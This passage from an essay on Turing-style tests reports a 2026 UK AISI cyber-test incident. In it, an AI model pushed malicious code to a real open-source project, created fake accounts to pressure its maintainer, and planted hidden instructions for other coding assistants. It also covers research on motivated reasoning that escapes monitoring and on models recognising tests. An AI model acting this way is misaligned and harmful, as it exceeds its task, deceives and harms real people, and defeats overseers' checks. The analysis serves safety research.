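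The drop from 73% to 36% also shows that whether the same network passes for human depends heavily on its prompt, so passing in a chat is weak evidence of how it will behave when someone asks it to do a job. A judge is also very unlikely to see a rare output in a five-minute conversation.

Results since then have been mixed. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish. The researchers had predicted that the language and culture would reveal the machine, but in 36 games, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. This met the study's criterion for passing, but with only 33 decided games, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 69%.

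Speech is harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners classified recorded dialogues correctly 73% of the time. People also did well in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), in which several humans and AI agents talked in timed group chats and guessed who was human. In *A moral Turing test*, people identified who had written a justification for a moral choice more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time. The largest study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), ran 72,191 tests on six tasks, from captioning images to holding a conversation.

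The proposals rely on an artificial discriminator, so the performance of AI judges matters more, and it has been poor. The nine AI models that judged the speech dialogues averaged 45%, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several classified most dialogues as human regardless of the input. In the group chats, AI examiners also did worse than people and too often answered "human". *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports on an experiment in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests.

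These judges were general-purpose models following instructions, whereas a discriminator in the proposed test would train on thousands of labeled examples. It could probably have done much better in the group chats, where the AI agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's. Message length alone would have helped a classifier, although short AI messages looked much like short human ones. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) provides 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment for comparing automated judges on equal terms. But even a good score on it would only show how well a judge does on conversations, and the most serious recent failures occurred while models were working on long tasks.

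### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 122 runs with seven models. In each run, a model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated company network. The testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking and left internet access on.

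One model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also planted hidden instructions for other AI coding assistants. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

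The fake accounts could help the attack only if the maintainer took them for people, so in this case passing for human was a means of doing harm.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief explained its conduct. A model on a long task periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer.

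After about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. With a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they had answered that an attack would cause harm.

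A discriminator that compared only these answers with human ones might have found nothing wrong, because the models answered questions about the attack as a decent person would and differed only in what they did. Checking the models' reasoning would not necessarily have exposed the problem either. Their arguments that the maintainer was simulated often relied on bad evidence, such as a file showing that the project used an AI assistant, which many human programmers also use. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and note that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed a similar incident at the company because the model's reasoning would have seemed to justify its actions. This is a problem for Christiano's suggestion that a learner attach an explanation to each step for the discriminator to judge.

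The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The last column applies the accuracy formula to this behaviour alone, assuming that human contestants never do it and the discriminator sees one run.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Best accuracy from this behaviour alone |
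|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 50.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 50.15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 50% |

A discriminator trained on records of human contestants would soon have identified Mythos 5, because five runs have a 99% chance of including at least one attempted attack. For Mythos 5.1, testers would need about 1,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an attempt. A score of zero can also mislead. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if those obstacles were smaller.

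The incident therefore doesn't show a system passing the proposed test and then doing harm. Nobody had trained these models to be indistinguishable from human security testers, and Mythos 5 would have quickly failed such a test. The models also went through reinforcement learning after learning to predict human text. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that rewarding the models for finishing tasks contributed to the attacks, although their evidence is indirect. If they are right, the incident supports both Christiano's remark about reward and Cohen and Hutter's distinction between imitators and other systems.

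### Models that recognise a test

The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to recognise that they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, much less often than the newer models did. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had improved or had only become better at noticing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point.

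In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra said that its tool results were fabricated. It may therefore have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, and might act differently on the real internet. The researchers still count its attacks as violations because the instructions forbade attacking outsiders, even in a simulation.

Models can also be wrong about whether they are in a simulation. In the real incident, Mythos 5 described a living person as simulated. In one of the later simulations, it examined a security certificate and concluded that it had reached the real GitHub, the website where programmers share code. So a model that would behave well if it knew the stakes were real could still do harm if it believed it was in a simulation.

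These experiments also bear on Cohen and Hutter's reply to the Deceptive Alignment argument. They argued that a subagent in an imitator would have no reason to think about the world outside its own calculation. Current models do reason about whether their actions reach the outside world. But they have used tools and been rewarded for the results, and Cohen and Hutter's imitator has no such experience. The experiments therefore cannot settle whether a system trained only to imitate would reason this way.

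Testers have responded by making their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) describes test runs that models could not reliably distinguish from real use. This reverses the roles in Christiano's game, since the testers now produce the imitations and the AI model acts as the discriminator. The results are informative only if the model cannot tell the tests from real use.
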